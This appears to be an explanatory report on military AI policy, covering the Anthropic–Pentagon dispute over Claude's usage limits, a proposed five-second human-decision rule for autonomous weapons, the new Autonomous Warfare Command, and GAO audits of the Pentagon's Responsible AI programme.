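The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon offers little evidence that the limits reduced combat power. Claude was reportedly helping to process targets on the first day of the war with Iran, when the dispute had already begun, so the company's restrictions evidently did not prevent that use. The Pentagon may have lost time replacing a model in the middle of a war, but nobody has published an estimate. Any delay would have resulted from the two sides' failure to agree, for which each can blame the other, rather than from Claude's limits blocking a strike.

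### A five-second minimum

In April 2026 ARI proposed that Congress pass a law giving a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI chose five seconds because it falls within the three-to-seven-second range from the driving study.

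The five-second pause would make little difference to most attacks, since a drone flying at 25 metres a second covers only 125 metres in that time. The rule would be much more harmful in close naval defence, where a crew may have only nine seconds to launch against a supersonic missile, but the exemption is meant for such cases. The proposal therefore addresses the best argument against requiring human control, which is that some defences must act at machine speed. Congress would still have to define "defensive" carefully, because a military could also claim that a drone hunting missile launchers is defending someone.

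It is harder to say what the pause would prevent. The crew that shot down the Tornado had between ten seconds and a minute, the crew of the *Vincennes* had several minutes, and the staff who reviewed the Minab target had years. All of them had more than five seconds and still relied on wrong information. ARI accepts that, besides time, operators need training, well-designed displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

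The rule also works poorly with many weapons or with no radio link. If 100 drones find targets at once, one operator who considers each for five seconds needs more than eight minutes. If all the pauses run at the same time, the drones comply with the law, but the operator has looked at perhaps one target. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can use the five seconds, and the drone would need a waiver. A commander in Ukraine would constantly need waivers unless pilots chose the targets before losing contact.

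ARI's other proposal, which may do more good, would require suppliers to document what data an AI system was trained on, where it was tested, how it is known to fail, and where troops should not use it before the Pentagon buys it. Users of Maven's image recognition could have learned in advance from such a document that its training data included very few images of Ukraine.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

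On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, intended to field autonomous weapons faster. It would bring the armed services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials plan to choose a commander by 7 January and want the command to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Fully creating the command requires legislation. If Congress does not act, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

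The command's mission statement covers building cheap unmanned weapons quickly, adapting them and "winning the cost exchange". It doesn't mention reliability or human control, but it is too short for the omission to prove much. In the plan, Hegseth's advisers try to fix divided programmes, purchasing powers and career paths for robotics specialists, which suggests they think these problems have held drones back. A rule requiring human approval would not explain any of them.

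### Whether the requirements slow adoption

The Pentagon introduced its main safeguards for AI partly to speed up adoption. Its "Responsible AI" programme, which dates from 2021, aims to make systems trustworthy so that troops will hesitate less to use them. A 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks. GAO's October report found that 29 were still incomplete in April 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). As of February, the office running the programme had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

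GAO also found that the council coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials in four parts of the department said more collaboration would have helped solve problems they ran into during that time. The Air Force, for example, had trouble learning from other organisations while it set up its own oversight. Bot Mutiny adds that the Marine Corps could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much targeting work happens.

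These findings are weak evidence that too little guidance can slow adoption. The DoD Office of Inspector General reached a similar conclusion about policy documents that were still in draft in June 2024. It warned that the delays left responsibilities unclear and might be keeping the Pentagon from getting the full benefit of AI. Both findings come from auditors, who tend to see missing paperwork as a problem, and neither group measured how much sooner any system would have reached troops with the guidance in place.

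Evidence that the safeguards slow adoption is no better. The department reported 378 uses of AI in February 2026, so the programme has not stopped AI from spreading. In many cases it may hardly have applied. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), GAO asked ten organisations about one use each, and four said their use had no requirements matching the Responsible AI principles. Three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output. A requirement that nobody has applied to a system cannot have delayed it, though ten hand-picked examples can't represent all 378 uses.

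A useful comparison would match similar AI systems that faced different requirements, and record how long each took to reach troops and whether the troops were still using it a year later. It would also have to account for staffing, because a critic could blame a requirement for a delay caused by a shortage of reviewers. A review that takes ten people one week could take three people three weeks. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office reorganised.
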